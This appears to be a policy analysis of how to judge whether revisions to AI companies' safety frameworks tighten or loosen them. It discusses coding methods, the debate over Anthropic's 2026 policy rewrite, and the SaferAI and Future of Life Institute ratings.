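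Interaction can also make a count too pessimistic. Once a framework has dropped a consequence, removing the test that triggered it does little further harm, but the coder records a second full loss. Scoring schemes can similarly give one change too much weight. When xAI weakened its promise to have outside red teams test its safeguards, Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores on three criteria, which covered outside checks of safeguards, outside replication of tests, and independent auditors. The change could fairly affect all three, but it then counts three times as much as a change that affects only one.

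A practical remedy is to code each if-then rule twice, first as separate commitments and then as a whole. For the whole rule, the coder asks whether a model that would have triggered the old response would still trigger an equally strong one. A rule whose tests improved but whose response became optional would count as weaker overall, and the separate codes would show which commitment had weakened.

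### The same words with more capable models

Developers left 230 of the 536 earlier commitments unchanged, and every method above scores those as zero. But the developers' models became much more capable over the same period, so an unchanged commitment can permit more risk than it did before.

Suppose a developer promises safeguards that block 95% of serious attempts at misuse, and people make 1,000 such attempts a year. If each of the 50 that get through has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 0.05%. A new model that made each successful attempt ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe would raise the risk to about 0.5%, even though the developer had kept its promise.

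Welfare state researchers know this problem well. Radaelli and Rangoni note that a government that doesn't adjust benefits for inflation has cut them in practice, even though nobody voted for a cut. Sowula (2023) similarly warns in *The end of welfare states as we know them* that measures of what a government provides can mislead if they ignore changes in what people need.

Rising capability can also make unchanged text more demanding, because a fixed capability threshold requires nothing extra until a model reaches it. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity had not changed for more than a year before Astra met it.

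The pace of progress affects how much an edit matters. Suppose Anthropic had dropped the fourfold-compute trigger from version 2.2 of its policy but kept a six-month limit between full assessments. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first and dropping the compute trigger would not delay any assessment. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase would take less than four months, and a developer that waited the full six months would be testing after a ninefold increase.

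For this reason, a researcher should note whether each limit is tied to a level of risk, a level of capability, the calendar, or whatever competitors or recent history make normal. Google DeepMind tied its threshold for AI research to recent history when it switched to "historical rates". Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024 and the historical average later rose to 2. A model would count as doubling the pace at 2 units a year under the fixed baseline, but only at 4 under the moving one. The gap would keep widening as the average rose, even if the framework were never edited again.

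These effects should be judged separately, as changes in what the unchanged text permits. Counting them as weakened commitments would make almost every framework seem to loosen every month, and readers couldn't tell what a developer had decided to change from what had changed around it. With separate judgements, an assessor can report, for example, that a developer tightened its wording slightly but that the risk its framework permits probably rose.

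### What to publish with a verdict

A single verdict is acceptable as a headline if readers can see how it was reached and what would overturn it. For that they need the counts for each type of commitment, the verdict under several rules, and the weights at which the verdict changes. This is what the counts might look like for an invented revision:

| Type of commitment | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
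|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers and consequences | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Scope and method of tests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure and outside parties | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Governance | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Security and other protections | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 15 |

The weakening share is 56%, which makes the revision a slight loosening, but the balance is +0.39, which makes it a clear tightening. Dominance gives no verdict, and a priority rule that covers triggers and consequences classifies the revision as a loosening.

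Most of this disagreement comes from how much weight people give to additions and to triggers and consequences. If all commitments are equally important, the revision is a tightening as long as additions get more than 0.13 of full credit. But if each trigger or consequence counts for more than 4.25 ordinary commitments, the revision is a loosening even when additions get full credit. A good summary would say that the developer loosened the rules on when it must act and promised more reporting and oversight, and would give 4.25 as the weight above which the revision counts as a loosening.

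Researchers should choose the central commitments and any weights before they read the new version, and record the date they chose them, because a rule that seems remote then can soon apply to a real model. They should report mixed and neutral changes as a range.

Zhu's released coding sheet is detailed enough to produce such a profile for all twelve revisions. Even without the categories, a line of figures is more useful than a label. For Microsoft's 2026 revision, it would read: "9 commitments weakened, removed or relocated, 4 strengthened, 8 added and 27 unchanged; looser if an addition is worth less than about 0.6 of a loss, tighter if more."

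## Disagreement over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

By Zhu's counts, version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's policy whether its additions get no weight or full weight. The people who argued most about the rewrite hardly disputed this. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, says its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause, and thinks this improved the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep those promises, but wants it held to account for breaking them. They mostly agree about what changed, but disagree about what to compare the new policy with and how much harm a broken promise does.

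### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post that gives personal views and not the company's, makes roughly this argument:

1. A good safety policy lowers risk as much as possible for what it costs the company. Binding the company tightly is not a goal in itself.
2. Demanding targets work when a company can reach them. Anthropic built strong filters against weapons misuse largely because the old policy required them.
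3. The next targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing protection against state-backed hackers within two years, and the company could manage that only by pausing, potentially for years.
4. Unreachable targets do harm, because they misdirect staff and create pressure to find that a model isn't dangerous.
5. A pause by Anthropic alone wouldn't help, since rivals would carry on and the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to move governments.

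Karnofsky concludes that achievable public goals, frank risk reports and outside review will lower risk more than the old requirements did.

On the fourth premise, Karnofsky admits there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. He also suspects that the old policy led Anthropic to put too much effort into protecting model weights and too little into ordinary security.

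The best reply in the discussion of Karnofsky's post comes from a LessWrong user called aysja, who argues that if a company is tempted to understate danger when admitting it would be expensive, that is a reason to doubt whether it can govern itself, yet Anthropic responded by committing itself to less. Karnofsky answers that he meant psychological pressure, which people feel in any well-run organisation. That is fair, but Anthropic still has customers and investors who would dislike bad news about a model, so removing the threat of a pause removes only one reason to understate danger. Outside review would help counter the others, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic should ideally be required to get it at a lower level of capability.

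The second premise also has a gap. The filters show that the old policy could drive safety work, but not which part of it did. Karnofsky credits a public goal that leadership visibly supported, so that anyone who endangered it met resistance. Mowshowitz thinks the prospect of having to stop was a stronger incentive. Anthropic had both before February 2026, so the filters fit either explanation.

### GovAI's preference for honest limits

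Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis and speak only for themselves, began with a rather negative view and became more positive as they studied the policy. They see three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the exception for careless competitors when the time came. That would reward it for arguing that its models added little risk.
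- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last course, because honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that the company won't follow.

Their own suggestions show that there were other options, though. They say Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain capability. It could have done either while dropping the promise to pause. Their argument therefore supports version 3.0 over the old policy, but not over a stricter version 3.0. The bad incentive also remains, since Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors already pose.

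Anthropic could also have left the old policy in place until it needed the exception, then invoked the exception publicly to raise the alarm. Karnofsky thinks nobody would have been alarmed, and that other developers would have learned they could scrap commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. He may be right, but nobody has tried this approach.

Williams and Freund say their overall verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react. They hoped rivals would copy the roadmap and risk reports, but feared they would use the rewrite as an excuse to loosen their own frameworks. The record since then is mixed, as Meta and xAI loosened their conditions for dangerous models within four months but Google DeepMind tightened its framework. These changes don't show that Anthropic influenced anyone, since Meta could easily have been drafting its revision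 before February. Internal documents or interviews would be better evidence of influence than the dates.

### The old policy as written and as applied

Karnofsky, Williams and Freund all compare version 3.0 with what Anthropic would actually have done under the old policy, whereas a coder compares it with what the old policy required. This difference can reverse the verdict on whether the rewrite made the policy stricter or looser.

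Suppose a pause at the right moment would prevent 20 units of harm, while the new goals and reports would prevent 3. If Anthropic was certain to pause as promised, the old policy was far better. If there was only a 10% chance that it would have paused, the promise prevented an average of 2 units, and the new policy is slightly better. The two policies are equal at a 15% chance.

Nobody knows the real figure, but few people in this debate thought it was high. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, had expected the company to relax its security requirements before it had to meet them.

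However, a promise can have value even if the company would eventually break it. Williams and Freund note that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. If fear of that damage prevented another 2 units of harm in the example, the old policy would be worth 4 and would again be the better one.

Expected conduct is also a dangerous standard to use alone. If nobody believed a developer's promises, the developer could delete all of them from its framework and, by this standard, would not have loosened it. This is a good reason to code the text first and to report separately any estimate of what the developer would have done.

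### Mowshowitz on reliance and trust

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), does not argue that Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. His complaint is about the people who believed it:

1. Anthropic's staff told people that the policy bound the company.
2. People relied on this when they decided whether to support Anthropic or work there.
3. Anthropic benefited from the impression and did not correct it.
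4. Anyone who breaks a promise that others relied on should pay a price, even if breaking it was right.

He concludes that Anthropic has made it harder for others to trust and coordinate with it, and that readers should treat its new "commitments" as statements of intent.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to abandon it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic in writing that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He now says he was describing the policy's text, not claiming that it would never change. The most persuasive evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3.0 but wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of the original text, made the commitments look far firmer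 than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

Habryka compares the change to a website that assures a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then rewrites the policy a week later and shares them. The comparison captures the false impression well but overstates the harm. The website shares the messages before anyone can object, whereas Anthropic announced its change before it had released a model that the old policy would clearly have stopped.

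The premise that people relied on the policy is weaker. Karnofsky accepts that it is probably partly true but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans as a result. Thomas thinks the policy played some part in recruitment, though less than talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic also reserved the right to change the policy, and from October 2024 the policy included an exception that applied if competitors were careless. Careful readers therefore had some warning that the commitments could change, though people who had only spoken to staff might not have.

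Whether people relied on a policy doesn't affect whether a revision tightens or loosens it. Suppose two developers delete identical promises. One had called its policy an experiment, and the other had used its policy to recruit. Both deletions are coded the same way, though only the second developer has let its recruits down. But lost trust should affect how much people value a developer's next promises. Someone who used to give Anthropic an 80% chance of keeping a burdensome promise, and now gives it 50%, should discount the new promises in version 3.0 accordingly.

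This discount applies less to reports that Anthropic has already published. In his second post on the policy, Mowshowitz finds new information in the first Risk Report about safeguards against sabotage and biological weapons. He also accepts Karnofsky's point that a report is more likely to be candid if it can't block a release. But he objects to the lack of any gate before release. Anthropic promises a "strong argument" that a model is safe but judges the strength of that argument itself, and he doubts that Anthropic will stop finding its arguments convincing when he does.

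### Moving the goalposts

Anthropic and three other companies have weakened their pledges to pause. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* call this "moving goalposts" and say it has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's full report recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. The implied argument is that these companies changed their danger thresholds as their models approached them, and that a threshold protects people only if it stays fixed.

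One detail in GovAI's analysis closely fits this charge. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed this threshold two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. The next threshold required a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

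Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that the old thresholds were set in the wrong place. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. More powerful models exist by the time longer laboratory studies finish. Anthropic had also met an earlier requirement in May 2025, when it switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is a decent case for replacing the thresholds with something easier to measure, but a weaker one for replacing one of them with a higher threshold that is also hard to measure.

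The rewrite probably wasn't a sudden reaction to the trouble with the research threshold, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025. But that timing is a problem for Anthropic, because in May 2025 it published version 2.2, which still opened with the original public commitment, while a senior adviser was arguing internally for a very different approach. Anthropic had not yet decided to change course, and according to Mowshowitz the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release, but a job applicant reading version 2.2 that summer would still have wanted to know that a senior adviser was pushing to replace it.

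### Questions of fact

Some of these disagreements are about predictions, and there is already some evidence on a few of them. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to admit danger more readily when the admission does the company less harm. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the threshold for automated AI research fits this prediction. But it made the announcement in a stock market filing, where leaving out a known risk could have legal consequences, so it may have had to be frank anyway.

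Mowshowitz feared that Anthropic would use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead regardless of the risk. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The delay Amodei announced in November is the first real test. Mowshowitz set no minimum length or cost, so people can still dispute whether the delay meets his condition. A voluntary delay also doesn't refute Karnofsky, who doubted only that a company would slow down significantly because a policy required it to.

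The roadmap will test whether public goals work without the threat of a pause. Anthropic met its red-teaming goal almost three months early, but it had chosen goals it thought it could achieve. A broad improvement in security, due by July 2027, should be a harder test, particularly if it starts to slow other work.

Karnofsky and a commenter on his post also disagree about the law. Karnofsky says that regulators haven't come close to requiring companies to pause. The commenter objects that under the EU's Code of Practice, companies are already supposed to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Who is right depends on whether the EU's AI Office ever rejects a company's own determination.

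### Questions of weight

No amount of evidence would settle other disagreements. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that critics of the rewrite tended to talk about promises and duties, while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka agrees with both sides. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for having promised it. Someone who cares mainly about future risk will give less weight to that responsibility.

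The hardest question is what to do when tests can't show whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky doesn't want Anthropic to stop on ambiguous evidence, because stopping alone has serious downsides and might persuade nobody. Because of the same ambiguity, aysja argues, no company knows which of its models are safe, so this is a poor time to give up red lines. Better tests would eventually shrink the problem, but the two sides disagree about what to do until then.

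## What repeated outside ratings show

Another way to reach a verdict on a revision is to use a fixed rubric. A rater scores both versions of a framework against the same weighted criteria and subtracts:

change = score of the later version − score of the earlier version

Subtracting a framework's earlier rating from its later one shows whether it was tightened (a positive difference) or loosened (a negative one) only if the criteria, the evidence and the rater's standards all stayed the same. In the published ratings, at least one of these has usually changed.

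### How SaferAI's criteria add up to a total

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, has the most detailed rubric. Stelling and colleagues used it to assess twelve frameworks in a study they published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. Each of its 65 criteria is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject.

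One criterion asks whether a developer has a policy of putting development on hold when its safeguards fall short. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy scored 50% on it. The criterion belongs to a group about turning a tolerance for risk into working rules:

| Part of the group | Weight | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators that a model has become riskier | 30% | 33% |
| Indicators that safeguards are strong enough | 30% | 24% |
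| Risk models showing that the two together keep risk acceptable | 20% | 10% |
| Policy on pausing | 20% | 50% |

The weighted average for this group is 29%. The group makes up 65% of a dimension called risk analysis and evaluation. The other 35% is for defining how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic scored 7% on that, which brings its score for the dimension to 21%. It scored 26% for identifying risks, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. The four dimensions count equally, so its total is 34%.

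If Anthropic had deleted its policy on pausing and changed nothing else, its score would have fallen by 50 points on the criterion, 10 on the group, 6.5 on the dimension and 1.6 on the total, which would have gone from 34% to 33%.

One improvement elsewhere could have cancelled even that drop. Anthropic scored 25% for having a board committee that oversees decisions about risk, a criterion worth 2.5% of the total. If it had also set up a committee that scored 90%, as OpenAI did, it would have gained 1.6 points and its total would have stayed the same.

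A developer whose commitments were already weak loses few points by removing them. Google DeepMind scored 10% for its policy on pausing, so deleting that policy would lower its total score by about 0.3 points. The scores on individual criteria are therefore much more informative than the total about the direction of a single revision.

### Two revisions scored before and after

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in August and September 2025, while Stelling and colleagues were still working on the study. The study lists the criteria on which each company's score fell. xAI lost marks for dropping outside tests of its safeguards and for replacing "would" with "may", and Google DeepMind for changes such as vaguer thresholds and less specific monitoring.

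The study doesn't give the old scores, but the seven-step scale limits what they could have been. For instance, a criterion that fell to 10% must have been at 25% or higher. The shares of the total in this table are new calculations from the published weights.

| Developer | Criterion on which the score fell | Share of total | Score after | Lowest possible score before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside verification of safeguards against misuse | Up to 4.4% | 0% | 10% |
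| xAI | Outside repetition of safeguard tests | 1.5% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | External auditors | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | Procedures for escalating incidents | 1.6% | 50% | 75% |
| xAI | Sharing information with other companies and governments | 0.4% | 25% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring whether safeguards still work | 2.0% | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | Definition of risk thresholds | 2.2% | 25% | 50% |
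| Google DeepMind | Definition of acceptable risk | 2.3% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Committee that advises management on risk | 0.8% | 10% | 25% |

If each score fell by the smallest possible step and no others changed, xAI's total would have dropped by about 1 point and Google DeepMind's by about 1.5.

xAI's loss on outside verification may not have affected its total at all. Under SaferAI's rules, the score for outside verification counts only if it is higher than the average score for the company's own measures, which for xAI was 19%. SaferAI did this because a company can show accountability in more than one way. As a side effect, a company with mediocre measures of its own can drop weak outside checks at no cost.

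SaferAI had also published ratings in July 2025, before either revision. That round used 65 criteria too, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), so the totals should be roughly comparable:

| Developer | July 2025 | March 2026 | Was the March score for a newer framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | No |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | No |
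| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | Yes |

(Anthropic had released version 3.0 by March, but the study mentions it without scoring it. SaferAI updated its online ratings again in July 2026.)

xAI's fall of 2 points fits the estimate. Google DeepMind's total didn't move, even though the losses in the table should have cost it at least 1.5 points, so other scores must have risen. One of them was for basing its thresholds on risk models, which went from 25% in the December version of the study to 50% in the March version and added 0.8 points. The study names the criteria on which these two revisions lowered a score but not any on which they raised one. Its lists are good evidence that both companies weakened particular commitments, but they can't show whether either framework became looser overall.

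### How much scores move when the text doesn't

Anthropic and Meta each lost a point even though the raters had not scored a new framework from either, so the raters had changed their minds. Between December and March, they lowered Meta's score on pausing from 75% to 50% and raised OpenAI's from 25% to 50%, though neither company published a new framework in those months. Four of OpenAI's scores changed, two up and two down, and its total stayed at 33%.

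Five developers have only one labelled version of their framework, so they serve as controls. G42's total fell by one point between the two versions of the study, while the totals for Amazon, Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA stayed the same. A one-point change in a total, or a single step on one criterion, is therefore too small to show that a framework changed unless the raters can point to the sentence that caused it. Stelling and colleagues point to such sentences for xAI and Google DeepMind, so their lists are more convincing than the totals.

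No one knows how much other raters' scores would differ. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it left no second, independent set to compare them with.

### SaferAI's first round

SaferAI first rated the companies in October 2024. By July 2025, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had fallen, while Meta's had risen from 14% to 22%, passing Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind scored 20% in July 2025, down from about 28% if its first score was twice Meta's, as Semafor reported.

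SaferAI's method changed significantly between the two rounds of ratings, according to an earlier version of Stelling and colleagues' study, although Semafor says that SaferAI ran "the same analysis" both times. In the first round, SaferAI counted everything a company published, including research papers and the reports that accompany individual models, but from 2025 it counted only the frameworks. It wanted a fairer comparison, because some companies publish far more than others, and it saw a framework as a lasting commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. SaferAI also says that the first round was more limited in scope, so the criteria changed as well as the evidence.

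This shift would hurt companies that publish a lot of safety research, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their scores could have fallen even if their frameworks had improved. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind made a similar objection to the July ratings, saying they left out some of its safety work.

Meta is the only one of the three companies for which the effect of the new rules can be separated from the effect of the framework. It had no framework in October 2024, so it would have scored 0% under the 2025 rules. Its first framework therefore added 22 points, but its published score rose by only 8 because the new rules removed the 14 points it had earned from other documents.

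### Linking scores when the rubric changes

To separate the two effects for Google DeepMind, someone would have to score its 2024 framework against the 2025 criteria. The published change then splits into two parts:

published change = (new text, new rubric − old text, new rubric) + (old text, new rubric − old text, old rubric)

The first bracket measures how much the framework changed, and the second measures how much the scoring changed. Google DeepMind's published score fell by about 8 points, from 28% to 20%. If version 1.0 of its framework, from May 2024, would have scored 17% under the 2025 criteria, then the framework improved by 3 points and the new scoring accounts for a fall of 11. If version 1.0 would have scored 23%, then the framework worsened by 3 points and the new scoring accounts for the other 5. The published scores are compatible with either case, so we can't infer the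 direction of the revision from them.

Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its framework with version 2.0 in October 2024, the same month as SaferAI's first round of ratings, so a rater would have to find out which version SaferAI had used.

Scoring the new text with the old rubric is also useful, because two rubrics can give different results for the same revision. If a developer drops a promise to pause and creates a board committee on risk, a rubric with no criteria for governance would show a loosening, while one with SaferAI's weights could show no change. The direction is fairly secure if both rubrics show the same one; otherwise, the answer depends on what the rater thinks a framework is for.

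The raters should score the old and new texts together, in random order and without dates, so that any change in their standards affects both equally. They should also rescore some frameworks that haven't changed since an earlier round. If the scores for those rise by two points on average, the raters have become more generous, and a two-point rise for a revised framework is little evidence that it improved.

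Scoring old frameworks can also reveal dropped commitments that current scores don't show. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework promised a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, which Stelling and colleagues mention in a footnote. OpenAI now scores 0% for identifying unknown risks, as do eight of the other eleven developers, and none scores more than 10%. The criteria for this make up 5% of the total score. If the beta framework had scored 50% on them, dropping the promise would have lowered OpenAI's total by 2.5 points, more than xAI lost in its whole revision.

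### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. A panel of experts grades each company in six domains, which include current harms, governance and information sharing as well as frameworks. The institute converts the grades to the American university scale, where an A is 4.0 and a B is 3.0, and averages the six domains.

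The latest report from the Future of Life Institute gives these grades for its last two editions:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall score, summer 2026 | Safety Frameworks domain, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− |
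| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Only Meta's overall grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. Some of these changes may be tiny. OpenAI appears to have dropped from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the 2.3 for a C+, and the text of the same report lists its grade as C+.

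The index and SaferAI both rank Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent ratings would provide, because the institute takes its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers decide the grades. For third place, SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

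### Steady scores and weaker pledges

Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.64 in summer 2025 to 2.66 in summer 2026, even though the company gave up its unilateral promise to pause in between. The 2026 report says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" such pledges.

Part of the explanation is that safety frameworks are one of six domains, so a drop of a full letter there, from B to C, would lower the overall score by only 0.17. Pausing comes under one of the domain's four indicators, risk analysis and evaluation. If reviewers weighted the four equally and marked Anthropic down by a full letter on that indicator alone, its overall score would fall by 0.04. If four reviewers graded the governance domain, one of them could offset that drop by raising Anthropic's grade there from C to B.

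The panel also grades companies against absolute standards rather than on how they have changed. Anthropic's framework was still the most detailed of the nine, with definitions, risk tiers and threat models. The reviewers credited Anthropic for outside reviews of its risk reports, which it introduced in the same revision that removed the promise to pause.

The finding about weakened pledges comes from the reviewers' written comments, which are better evidence of direction than the grades because the reviewers were explicitly comparing a framework with its predecessor. But the finding rests on fewer people than the summary suggests. The summary attributes the criticism to "reviewers", but in the detailed section the remark about Anthropic comes from one reviewer, and the remarks about the other three companies also come from "one reviewer". The changes in the frameworks themselves support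 the criticism most clearly for Anthropic and Meta.

### What else changes the grades

The Future of Life Institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time. It used the same six domains in December 2025, but the list of indicators keeps growing. Stelling and colleagues counted 33 in a 2025 edition, the winter edition had 35, and the latest has 37. The two newest, on major safety incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, so its grade for current harms may be lower than it would have been under the old list. If so, another domain must have improved for the overall score to stay the same.

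The panel also changes slightly. Most of the seven reviewers in 2026 had served before, and one was new. Each reviewer chooses how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a grade moved because the company changed, a reviewer's standards changed, or a different person was grading. For the 2026 edition, reviewers received a summary of American state laws such as California's SB 53. The institute told them to treat it as background, but it could still have raised their expectations.

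Even the grading scale is unclear. The full report uses pluses and minuses, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, but the Future of Life Institute's page for the index lists only whole letters. Suppose three reviewers give a company B−, C+ and C+ in one domain. The average is 2.43 with the pluses and minuses and 2.33 without them. A similar gap of 0.1 in every domain would be five times as large as Anthropic's change over the whole year, so comparing editions requires checking that both used the same scale.

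The number of rated companies grew from six in 2024 to nine in 2026. The panel doesn't grade on a curve, so adding companies doesn't affect anyone's score, but a company's rank depends on how the others score. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and it gained one of those two places because xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The ratings can also miss recent changes or make old ones look new. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the July edition does not cover version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which came out that month and narrowed the conditions for a delay. In the 2026 report, the institute praises Google DeepMind for adding manipulation to its framework, but Google had done that in September 2025, before the previous edition came out.

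Companies can also get credit without having a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a D− for safety frameworks, although neither has published one, because reviewers gave them a little credit for having safety teams and signing voluntary commitments. If Z.ai published even a weak framework next year, its grade would probably rise. That would be reasonable, since some framework is usually better than none, but it wouldn't show that an existing framework had become stricter. Meta's rise in SaferAI's ratings was of this kind.

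xAI is the best warning against treating overall grades as a measure of framework changes. It fell from D to F, which could easily pass for a sign that its framework had loosened. But it still got a D for its framework, which is better than its overall grade. It failed the current harms domain, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. It also didn't return the institute's survey, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators. Meanwhile, its framework revision of December 2025 was one of the few that leaned towards tightening.

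The institute could fix much of this by having reviewers regrade old evidence. It could mix last year's evidence on two or three companies into the new files, remove the dates as far as possible, and publish how much the grades changed. It should also ask reviewers to grade the change in each framework separately from its quality. A reviewer who thinks Anthropic's framework is the best of the nine but got worse this year can record the second opinion only in a comment.

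### Catalogues of common elements

METR's catalogue of common elements is simpler than either rating. It lists nine elements that frameworks tend to contain, such as conditions for halting development, timelines for evaluations, and internal and external oversight. Comparing two editions of the catalogue would show when a developer added or dropped a whole element and how quickly a practice spread between companies. This comparison needs no weights, and two people should seldom disagree about whether a framework mentions an element such as external oversight.

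When developers loosen a commitment, they usually keep a weaker form of it. A catalogue that records only whether a type of commitment is present would miss nearly all of those changes. It would also miss many outright removals, because a framework that drops one promise about oversight usually has others.

Conditions for halting development are harder to record. METR defines them as commitments to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before the developer can put appropriate protections in place. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy clearly meets that definition. In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for highly capable models and only in certain competitive situations. A lenient cataloguer would enter "yes" for both versions and show no change, while a strict one would enter "no" for version 3.0, which would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had deleted the promise. METR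 cautions that each policy is unique despite the common elements. A short quotation beside each entry would let readers see this kind of change.

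## Changes in text and changes in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its written security standard but gave its new model stronger protections than any of its earlier ones. On 14 May, it amended a footnote so that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Someone comparing the two versions of the policy would record the weaker standard but miss the added protection.

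Comparing texts can't show whether practice has changed, and most outside ratings either leave practice out or combine it with the text. The table gives the best-documented case for each combination of text and practice. Each case concerns a single commitment, not a whole framework.

| | Practice became stricter | Practice became looser or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Text became stricter | OpenAI made its Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach in 2025 and applied it to Astra in 2026 | No clear case; xAI's December 2025 revision comes closest |
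| Text became looser | Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard, then put it into force, in May 2025 | Anthropic fell short of some testing rules in its first year, then relaxed two of them in October 2024 |

### Looser text, stricter practice

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below each threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the ASL-3 protections, so it activated them. They were meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, whereas earlier models had defences against opportunistic theft. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started this work before any model required it, because it expected that one soon would. This is good evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does.

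The footnote has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have decided that protection against sophisticated insiders never belonged at this level, or it may have been unable to provide that protection in time, in which case the old wording would have put it in breach on release day. Suppose the old standard required security of 10 on some scale, the new one required 8, and Anthropic improved from 5 to 8. Its security rose by 3 but was still 2 short of the original promise. Both facts matter, and judging only the text or only the practice would leave one of them out.

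OpenAI has also expanded its use of outside evaluators while weakening its written commitment to them. In 2025 it replaced its promise of independent audits with a weaker promise of outside testing "when available and feasible". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But OpenAI started the pilot without revising its framework and could end it the same way, so a coder comparing versions of the framework would miss both changes.

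### Stricter text, stricter practice

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework, although the framework might not have required it before the 2025 revision made the threshold easier to reach.

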